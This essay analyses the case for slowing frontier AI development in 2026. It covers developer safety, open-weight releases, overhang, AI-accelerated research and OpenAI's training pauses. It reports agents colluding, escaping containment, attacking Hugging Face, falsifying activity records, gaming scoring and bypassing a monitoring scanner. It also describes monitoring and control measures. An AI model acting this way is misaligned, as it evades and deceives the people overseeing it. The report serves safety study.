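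The differences are large, but the models are more than a year old. NIST is also part of the Commerce Department, which enforces the chip controls against China. NIST's tests have been irregular. In Just Security's *Test Standardize Restrict Chinese AI*, a former State Department official recalls that government testers examined DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results then sat in the department for months.

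The British and American tests of Kimi K3 in July 2026 appeared within days. NIST reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the results don't show how much better American safeguards work. Kimi K3 was also less dangerous to begin with. It did not take full control of the target program in any of 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. A follower's weak safeguards do less harm while its models are less capable, but this will no longer be true if the follower catches up.

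Concordia AI's tests produced results similar to NIST's, and Concordia, as a Chinese organisation, has less reason than NIST to favour American companies. Its risk index combines a model's dangerous abilities with the strength of its safeguards. According to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, the index stayed low for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models, but rose sharply and then fell for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax.

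Concordia AI's later results are less reassuring. In May 2026, its *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold. Such an index can rise because models become more capable, even if developers are no less careful. Concordia AI had also just launched a new version of its testing platform, which may account for some of the increase.

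### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began a test in which tens of thousands of AI agents, supposedly isolated from one another, attempted hacking exercises. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Over five days, these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

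Many of the agents had exercises that were impossible to solve. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat. METR found agents that recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the activity records that METR evaluated. A break-in to OpenAI's own systems followed, but METR did not investigate it.

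The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which often made mistakes. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the report. Even so, the main findings are unusually well documented, because OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand complete records of what agents did and how they reasoned.

The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, using evidence collected up to 3 June, five weeks before the incident. Good published procedures did not keep the agents contained. This weakens the assumption that a careful leader is a safe one, but it doesn't show that followers are just as safe. A follower with models as capable as OpenAI's would face the same problem, perhaps with less monitoring.

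Comparing the number of known incidents would favour secretive companies, because the public might not hear of a similar accident at a developer that never lets in outside investigators. Chinese models can misbehave in similar ways. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3 escaped from a closed test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online.

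### Why released weights change the risk

A company that keeps its model's weights private runs the model on its own computers, so it can filter requests, watch for misuse, suspend accounts and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. None of these controls applies to someone who has downloaded an open-weight model, and their copy still works even if the developer deletes its own. The model is still trained to refuse harmful requests, but the user can undo this by training it a little more on examples of compliance. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concludes that nobody can contain a model after release, and proposes opening models in tiers as evidence of their safety accumulates.

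An open-weight developer therefore has to take its most important precautions before release. Moonshot did so with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. This should last longer than a trained refusal, because a user who wants the missing skill has to teach it to the model. Constantin gives the results of Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

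| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. It also left Moonshot behind an open-weight rival on the test, so the company gave up something for safety. But the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3, and anyone can now download a much better hacking tool than before. Moonshot announced the removal as fears of AI-powered hacking were growing, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company was also under pressure from the White House, which had accused it of using banned chips.

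China's government could require more, but it allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable, and notes that open models have spread Chinese technology around the world. Open models can also help defenders, as when Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to respond to the attack by OpenAI's agents (ChinaTechNews' *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026)).

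Open release creates another problem when a leader slows down alone. Suppose a closed model with a dangerous hacking skill would normally appear seven months before an open-weight model with the same skill. Software companies could use the closed model during those months to find and fix weaknesses in their software. If the leader slows down by three months and the follower doesn't, the companies have only four months before anyone can download a model with that skill.

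### When the follower is another American company

If one of the three leading developers slows down alone, the other two are likely to gain most. The three developers' scores on the safety index differ by at most 0.65 points, so the loss of caution would probably be small. If OpenAI paused and Anthropic took the lead, the new leader would have a higher score on the index than the old one.

The answer changes if the three leaders slow down voluntarily and other American companies don't. SpaceXAI received a failing grade and scored lower than Z.ai and Alibaba. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that SpaceXAI had a meaningful safety team, and found no procedure linking a dangerous test result to the decision to release a model. California's SB 53 applies to SpaceXAI as well as to the three leaders, so developers under the same law can differ widely in their safety practices.

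A national law covering all American developers would remove that problem and leave Chinese companies as the nearest followers. The evidence that followers are less careful is strongest for Chinese companies, which are also more likely to release the weights of their best models.

### Dangers other than accidents

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes two reasons Amodei gives to fear a Chinese lead. The first is that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". Amodei wrote this two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so "carefully preventing" overstates how careful the American companies are. The second is that China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones, even if its systems stayed under control.

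The second danger doesn't depend on carelessness. An AI system that reliably obeys an authoritarian government is more useful to it, so better alignment could make this danger worse while making accidents less likely. Tencent's safety report should therefore do little to reassure someone who objects to a Chinese lead on political grounds.

There is good evidence that politics shapes Chinese models. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. But Thorbecke points out that the Communist Party's concern with control also gives it a reason to fear AI systems that nobody controls.

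Censorship is much weaker evidence for military domination. Bauschard objects that Amodei doesn't say which capabilities China would lead in, by how much or for how long. Building drones also takes factories, minerals and trained engineers, so a slightly better model would not be enough to defeat another country. The objection is strongest if China leads by only a few weeks, and weaker if AI begins to improve itself quickly, since a short lead could then grow.

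Bauschard also cites a warning from the research group FP Analytics that China might attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed the United States was about to gain a lasting advantage. A longer American lead gives careful developers more room to slow down but could also make such an attack more likely.

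## When is a month of delay worth most, and can catch-up cancel it?

A month of delay is probably worth most just before models become dangerous, when researchers can study systems that closely resemble the dangerous ones. By that standard, late 2026 is a much better time to slow down than 2023 was. But a pause that stops only large training runs may barely delay later capabilities, because developers keep improving their methods and buying chips in the meantime. AI systems now do some of the research that improves those methods, so developers may accumulate more unused progress during a pause than they would have a few years ago.

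### Why a late delay should help more

Alignment researchers learn mostly by experimenting on existing models. A finding about how one model deceives its testers will help later only if dangerous models deceive people in a similar way. Developers change their training methods often, so findings made shortly before dangerous models appear are more likely to carry over.

This is why Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little. In September 2026, he wrote that current models, by contrast, are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He also worried that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If he is right, the most useful period for research had already begun when he wrote.

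By this reasoning, a late delay can add much more useful research than an early one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that only research on nearly dangerous models is useful, that these models exist for one year before dangerous ones arrive, and that the research field grows by 30% a year. Without a delay, 100 researchers work on these models for that year, which gives 100 researcher-years of useful work. A one-year delay long before these models exist raises the total to 130, because the field has an extra year to grow. A one-year delay once they exist raises it to 230, because 100 people work on them in the first year and 130 in the second.

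The early year of delay adds 30 researcher-years and the late year adds 130. If developers can delay only once, a guaranteed early delay is better only when the late one has less than a 23% chance of happening (30 / 130).

### What an early delay can do

Supporters of early delay think research on older models probably has some use, and they also value things that take longer to build. Training a good researcher takes years. The American pause on dangerous virus research lasted three years before the government had a review procedure ready. A late pause of a few months can't produce inspectors, laws or a treaty if nobody has started on them.

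Much of this preparation doesn't require slower development, though. In the 2023 debate, some supporters of a global moratorium asked governments to start monitoring compute and drafting rules immediately, and to stop the largest models later. Governments could have done the monitoring and drafting while companies carried on as before. The need for preparation is therefore a good argument for starting policy work early, but a weaker one for using up a limited lead early.

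People who plan to pause late may also do so too late, because they may not recognise the right moment. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold meant to give early warning that AI is speeding up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after the review was published, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. If the July models had already crossed it, a company that had planned to slow down at the threshold would have been almost four months late.

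Commercial resistance to a pause may grow as well. A company that has just sold shares to the public, as Anthropic did in November, has more to lose from a pause than it had in 2023. But rival companies' support for Amodei's essay suggests that willingness to slow down has also grown since the attack on Hugging Face. Endorsing an essay requires little of a company, so it is unclear whether visible danger is making companies more willing to pause faster than revenue is making them resist.

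### Belrose's case against a pause

In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would probably backfire. She pointed out that alignment research had advanced once researchers had capable models to work on. Before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, researchers had mostly done theory, argued about philosophy and run toy experiments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which led the theoretical work, later admitted that its efforts had failed. Belrose expected a pause to bring back those conditions, and people to accept plausible but false ideas because nobody could test them.

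She also thought that a temporary pause would make a sudden jump in capability more likely, because once it ended, developers would use all the accumulated chips and methods (the "overhang") at once. Society would then have less time to react to each new level of capability.

Belrose opposed even a successful global pause, because the authority needed to enforce it might become a tyranny. She put the chance of that at 30% to 40% if the pause worked, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from failed alignment at 1% to 2%. Anyone who accepts both estimates will reject nearly every long pause, however well timed. People who favour pauses usually put the risk from failed alignment far higher.

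Critics answered that the failure of the early theory was no evidence that newer methods would succeed. Belrose counted training models on human feedback as real progress, but it might only teach a model to play a nicer character. Researchers would also keep existing models during a pause and lose access only to newer ones. In 2023 the best existing model was GPT-4, while in late 2026 they would have agents that can break into another company's systems. Belrose's first objection therefore gets weaker the later a pause begins.

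Critics of Belrose's warning about overhang, a jump in capability after a pause ends, replied that nobody was proposing to pause and then remove every limit. They saw a pause as a stopgap until governments agreed on lasting rules. Belrose answered that they couldn't assume governments would agree, and that a pause with too few countries in it might just end. If she is right about that, her warning holds.

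### A 12-month stop

The size of an overhang is easiest to express in effective compute, which combines chips and methods in one number. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines it as how much more compute developers would have needed to match a newer model using the older model's methods. If the newer model used twice as much compute and its methods were twice as efficient, it has four times the effective compute of the older one.

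Suppose all large training runs stop for 12 months while developers double their stock of chips. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that methods become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, the first large run after the pause would have 6 × 2 = 12 times the effective compute of the last one before it. Under the slower estimate that Carlsmith cites, in which the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, it would have 5.7 times as much.

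But effective compute would also have grown 12-fold that year without a pause, so the first run after it brings the developer back to where it would have been, apart from the few months the run takes. That run also skips the models in between. If the developer had released a new model every three months, effective compute would have increased about 1.9-fold each time, and researchers could have studied four models in turn instead of facing the whole increase at once.

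A pause that also limits research or chip purchases leaves less to catch up. If E is the growth in effective compute during the pause, the delay that remains afterwards is 12 × (1 − ln E / ln 12) months:

| During the 12 months | Methods | Chips | First run afterwards | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only large runs stop | ×6 | ×2 | ×12 | none |
| Developers also buy no chips | ×6 | ×1 | ×6 | about 3 months |
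| Methods improve at half the usual rate | ×2.4 | ×2 | ×4.9 | about 4 months |
| Half the usual rate, and no new chips | ×2.4 | ×1 | ×2.4 | about 8 months |
| Methods do not improve at all | ×1 | ×2 | ×2 | about 9 months |
| Neither grows | ×1 | ×1 | ×1 | 12 months |

The real overhang would probably be smaller than the first row implies, because researchers couldn't test new methods at full scale and companies selling ageing models would have less money for chips. But companies might spend more than usual once the pause ended, to get ahead of each other.

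Even a pause that leaves no lasting delay can be useful if it comes at the right time. Suppose only large runs stop and models become dangerous at twice the present effective compute. Developers would then reach the dangerous level after 12 months instead of a little over three, giving researchers almost nine more months with models that are nearly dangerous. If the dangerous level is ten times the present one, the pause delays developers by less than a month, and they skip all the intermediate models. If it is 100 times, they reach it in month 22 with or without the pause.

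Belrose feared the second of these cases. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) argue more generally in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that an overhang does net harm only if faster progress later outweighs the time gained first. They add that developers may never use the overhang all at once, because the limits may last or regulators may lift them gradually. In the example, if effective compute could grow only at its old rate after the pause, the full 12-month delay would remain.

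Gradual lifting also carries a risk, since developers would keep many methods they had discovered but not used. Larsen and colleagues warn that these could leak to developers outside the agreement or be stolen. A company that broke the rules could also use them to catch up very quickly.

### Which inputs a lasting delay must limit

In the example, better methods account for 72% of the growth in effective compute, so stopping chip purchases achieves little by itself. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives evidence that this is realistic. It reports that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outside estimates of training compute have usually been too high. A cap on training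 runs at that level would have allowed most of these models, including some that advanced the frontier.

Kaplan's evidence comes from inside one company. Compute appears to play a larger role in public data, and in one dataset the compute used for the best models grew about 5,000-fold. Both findings can be true if compute mattered more in earlier years, or if outsiders have overestimated how much compute recent models used.

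Some of the progress in methods comes after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 made about equally good predictions after pretraining. Much of o3's advantage came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o scores 129 points on Epoch AI's capability index, and o3 scores 147. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the difference equals about 16 months of progress.

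A limit on pretraining alone, like the one OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested, would still let developers improve models through later training. Kaplan objects that it would encourage laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, according to Lorica. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may be good enough for developers to train further into a superhuman AI researcher. That system could probably help build more capable models despite the limit.

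Better data also make training more efficient. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained small models on different combinations. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, that is a 44-fold gain in six years, or less than twofold a year. This is much slower than sixfold a year, perhaps because they tested only small models, pretraining and public methods. Still, a rule against developing new algorithms would allow most of the gain they measured if companies could keep collecting and filtering data.

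Limiting compute for experiments might slow all of these routes. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers test ideas by training models. But many ideas take little compute to develop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) added up the compute behind methods used in two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that researchers could have developed about half of those methods with only eight H100 chips.

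However, the methods that need large experiments may be the most valuable. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gained at the frontier to replacing an older network design with the transformer, which today's language models use. The transformer's advantage grows with model size. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes a small training run only 1.1 times as efficient but a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Researchers limited to small runs could easily overlook such a method.

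Davidson nevertheless thinks that fixed compute would slow progress only slightly for this reason. Companies probably measure their progress every few months, and the size of training runs changes little in that time. So a lasting delay would have to limit reinforcement learning, experiments and probably work on data, as well as large pretraining runs. A large run occupies tens of thousands of chips for months, whereas a better way of filtering data may leave little for an inspector to find.

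### Is AI speeding up AI research?

All these estimates assume that methods keep improving at the usual rate. In autumn 2026, METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying whether AI had increased that rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models have been improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it.

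The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise stayed at its old rate. Unreleased models make that argument hard to maintain. METR also relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic removed from the published version, so outsiders can't check the reasons for its conclusion.

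Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up of its own in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its October 2026 safety report on the model of that name. AI wrote most of the company's production code by then, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). DeepMind's internal capability index had risen steadily. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and investment.

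A month later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told an interviewer that using AI to help build its successors was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026)). He may have been describing a recent change or using a looser standard than the October report. His remark included no measurements, so the report is better evidence for the period it covers.

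OpenAI's data suggest a recent acceleration. The company tested 13 of its models after pretraining, going back to GPT-3.5, on how well they predicted a fixed set of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the error has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. This doesn't mean capability is growing seven times as fast, and either AI assistance or larger training runs could produce the faster decline in error.

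Some acceleration also began before AI could do much research. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. AI probably now makes research considerably faster at Anthropic, but it is uncertain whether it does so at every frontier developer.

### How faster research changes a month

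Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' speed. Capability depends on both training compute and methods, so if compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast for progress to double. Finding new methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling output requires nine times as much labour.

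New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra therefore guesses that Anthropic's researchers now work about ten times as fast as they would without AI. Staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post from early 2026, estimated a speedup of only about 1.6 times for engineering work at OpenAI and Anthropic. The two higher figures are close to each other, but both are weak evidence because one comes from a simple model and the other from self-reports.

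If progress is twice as fast, capability gains that used to take developers 12 months take six. A month of delay then lengthens that period by a sixth instead of a twelfth. Alignment researchers may not lose anything if AI speeds up their work just as much, but legislators and outside reviewers will find it harder to keep up. In the 11 weeks that METR spent on its assessment, Anthropic made about as much progress as it used to make in 22 weeks.

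Faster research also makes overhang worse. In the earlier example, effective compute normally grows 12-fold a year. At twice the pace it would grow 144-fold, and if chips still only doubled, methods would have to improve 72-fold. A 12-month pause that stopped only large runs could then end with a jump in effective compute of up to 144-fold.

But a pause would also interrupt the process that makes research faster. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a loop in which better models do more research, which produces better models. If developers can't train better models, the existing ones keep helping, but their help stops improving. If progress would otherwise have kept accelerating, a pause would therefore delay the frontier by more than the simple calculation implies.

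Whether AI progress will keep accelerating is an open question. Cotra writes that naively extrapolating the acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson considers METR's findings strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating, because a shortage of compute for experiments could hold it back. Even without continuing acceleration, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, which he thinks is already more than the world can handle.

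## What has alignment research done with extra time?

Alignment researchers have rarely had extra time, so there is little direct evidence of what they would do with it. The best evidence comes from OpenAI, which twice paused some of its work in 2026. Afterward it had better security and stricter procedures but little new alignment science. Each pause lasted two weeks or less, which is too short for most research. AI agents can now do some alignment research faster than people, so a future delay could be more useful if researchers are allowed to use the strongest models during it.

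### What holds the research back

A delay gives researchers more time, but they may lack other things they need. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that human researchers are today's bottleneck, because there are far more exciting directions than people to pursue them. Some of the team work at Anthropic, where chips and new models are readily available. A university researcher might name compute or model access as the main bottleneck instead.

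| What is scarce | What a delay does by itself | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| People | Gives newcomers time to train | Salaries, fellowships, AI agents |
| Compute | Little, unless developers set some aside | Money, or a reserved share of chips |
| Access to the strongest models | Nothing for outsiders | Agreements with developers, or a law |
| Ideas | Helps, but unpredictably | More people, and better models to study |
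| Experiments that must follow one another | Allows more rounds | Faster experiments |

Calendar time helps most with experiments that depend on earlier results. Suppose a team needs six weeks to train a test model, examine it and design the next experiment. In six months, it can complete four rounds. With twice the staff and chips, it could try twice as many ideas in each round, but it would still need about eleven months to complete eight rounds.

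Outside researchers need an AI company's permission to study its internal systems. METR's three investigators had only six days at OpenAI to study the attack on Hugging Face, and slower frontier development would not have given them longer. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, and they could look for these only because OpenAI gave them access.

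How much compute alignment research gets depends on what managers at AI developers decide. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent systems. It dissolved the team less than a year later. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, said on leaving that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Leading developers rarely publish how much of their compute or staff goes to alignment, so outsiders can't tell whether the share is rising.

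### What one more year would add

Estimates of the field's size are rough. Stephen McAleese, who writes about AI safety, counted about 600 people working full time on technical AI safety in September 2025, and about 500 more on policy and other non-technical work. The technical group had grown by about 21% a year. The count is probably too low by now, since Anthropic alone had about 60 safety researchers in London by spring 2026.

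At that growth rate, the field would have about 760 technical researchers at the end of 2026 and 920 a year later. They would do about 840 researcher-years of work during 2027. If the field had always grown at 21%, all its work up to the end of 2026 would come to about 4,000 researcher-years, so one more year would add roughly a fifth. One more month would add about 65 researcher-years.

These totals count all work as equally useful. The extra year would add much more than a fifth to useful research if, as Amodei thinks, researchers learned little about dangerous models from experiments on older ones. It would add less if newcomers mostly need supervision in their first year.

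A fifth is not much if the problem is large. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith thinks that working out how to build superintelligence safely could take a huge amount of difficult work, and that human researchers are slow and scarce. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* argues that if humans have to do all the work themselves, developers would have to hold back frontier AI development a great deal, unless the problem turns out to be easy.

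### The pause of August 2026

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then let each kind of work resume once it judged the work safe. On 18 August it announced that it had also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. At that point, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it studied smaller runs.

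OpenAI had a second reason for stopping. On 7 August it had concluded that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed this on 1 September. Altman also told a journalist that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic responded that its own safeguards prevented the behaviour that might make such a pause necessary.

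OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company did with the extra time. Engineers isolated model-written programs from the rest of the system, cut risky work off from the internet and removed shared services that an attacker could exploit. They also extended automatic monitoring to all reinforcement learning and all tests involving tools for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step and flag anything suspicious for more thorough automated investigation. Staff who receive an alert should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is false.

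The investigators also read the model's reasoning, but ensuring that this reasoning is honest is an unsolved alignment problem. Anthropic and others have found that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real motives, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the company had designed its training to reduce the chance of models learning to lie in their reasoning. Two weeks of engineering can put such a monitor in more places, but finding out whether models will keep writing down their real reasons requires research.

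The changes to training were closer to alignment science. OpenAI began applying its main alignment techniques at more stages of reinforcement learning, trained models to be more honest about their actions and limitations, and tried to stop them from exploiting errors in their scoring. It gave no measurements of the effect of these changes. It described them as extensions of existing methods, so the pause let it apply existing knowledge more widely.

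Monitoring may slow OpenAI as much as the pause did. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used for the work being monitored. If that applied to all of a developer's compute, and effective compute grew sevenfold a year, the developer would need about a month to make up the loss. The actual delay is shorter because much of the compute goes to work that isn't monitored. But the developer needs the extra compute for as long as it keeps monitoring, and is protected throughout that time.

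### The pause of September 2026

On 20 September an OpenAI agent was practising searches on a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filter for the domain name system, which translates website names into network addresses, and used the gap to send questions to a public chatbot. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese account of the company's safety measures, reports that the monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run after two and a half hours, although its August rules had allowed 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm.

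OpenAI had already written a safety case for the run, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the work is safe. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying, "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The safety case also assumed that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Only the second assumption held, which was useful because OpenAI learned exactly what to repair.

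OpenAI then stopped all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until 1 October. It found the cause, added blocks in two independent layers of the network and tried to break through them. On 28 September, during the pause, it published guidelines for future safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities keep making AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear reactors.

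### How much of this was alignment science?

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the results of both pauses in November. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape from their isolated environments. A system called Control Room can stop a model's output quickly. Models have to pass one safety review before they move from research to staff use and another before public release.

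| Measure | Kind of work | Did it need a pause? |
|---|---|---|
| No live internet in frontier training | Security | Probably, since running work had to move |
| Continual attempts to break containment | Security | No |
| Stopping a model within 35 seconds | Security | No |
| Monitoring of all frontier models in research | Mostly security | Partly, until it covered risky runs |
| Safety reviews between stages | Procedure | No |
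| Safety cases | Procedure, using alignment evidence | Not to write, but a run may have to wait for one |
| Alignment training at more stages | Alignment | Only for the runs it changed |
| Alignment tests before staff use | Alignment | Only for the model being tested |

Most of the list is therefore security and procedure, and OpenAI could have done much of it while training continued. The pauses were necessary mainly because the old systems were unsafe to keep running. They also gave managers a reason to put repairs first. That effect is hard to measure, but it may explain why so much changed in three months.

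OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the 35-second limit starts only when someone decides to intervene. In September the monitors took up to 15 minutes to detect the problem, and the run continued for more than two hours after that. If staff spent most of those hours deciding what to do, a faster switch would have saved little time.

Security can help alignment research. Researchers can study a dangerous model for longer if it can't escape, and monitoring gives them examples of real misbehaviour. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI has concluded that developers can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so the company depends on containment at that stage.

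But the pauses also interrupted alignment work. In August, many of Astra's training and evaluation jobs were waiting to move to the new systems. OpenAI sensibly moved safety and alignment work first, but this also shows that some safety work had stopped. September's halt to evaluation and tool use must have stopped more, since researchers couldn't test the strongest models or use them as assistants.

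A smaller pause in July had a clearer benefit for alignment. OpenAI had given staff a new model that could work alone for long periods. The model once found a way around a scanner that checked its actions, and wrote in its reasoning that it was doing so. OpenAI withdrew the model from staff, built new tests from incidents like this one and began to monitor whole sequences of actions, because each step could look harmless by itself. It also found that the model remembered instructions less reliably during long tasks. Changing the model's training to fix this improved its alignment, according to IT Brief UK.

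In that case, researchers had a specific failure to study, a model that showed it, and a change they could test. Stopping staff use was presumably also much less disruptive than stopping training. The August hold on the largest run could be similarly useful, because OpenAI made resuming the run conditional on more evidence of alignment.

### AI agents as alignment researchers

If the main shortage is of researchers, AI agents could relieve it much faster than training new people would. Carlsmith uses Leike's term "alignment MVP" for AI that can do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Developers with such a system can do everything that people alone could have done, in less time. No system has reached this standard across the field, but agents already do some parts of the work better than people.

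Wen and colleagues gave AI agents the open research problem of training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. The problem matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and used the results to choose what to try next, and they outperformed human researchers.

In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic tried a wider range of problems. They asked Claude agents to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, in small open models. Each failure had a benchmark, so the agents could try a method, see the score and try again. The agents improved all ten scores without making the models less capable. The best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had not seen, in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

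Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* compared AI agents with 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap in safety, compared with 20% for the researchers. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve their results.

A person with several months instead of eight hours might have done much better, and a model 4.7 times the size of a small one is still far from the frontier. The comparison does show that agents can do useful work when someone has already defined the failure and built a reliable way to score it. But alignment researchers worry most about failures they can't reliably score, such as a model that behaves well only because it suspects a test.

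### Which research is worth doing?

Someone also has to choose what to study. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models make this choice by showing them pairs of safety research proposals and asking which was better. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The test kept only judgements in which the researchers reported strong confidence, which left 92 pairs.

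The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would agree on 77%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model beat chance by a little over a third as much as a researcher would. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the model may have done barely better than guessing.

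One reader of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers who set the human standard spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the model had little chance to think or search the web. Agreement with experts doesn't prove a proposal is good, since experts sometimes misjudge which research will succeed.

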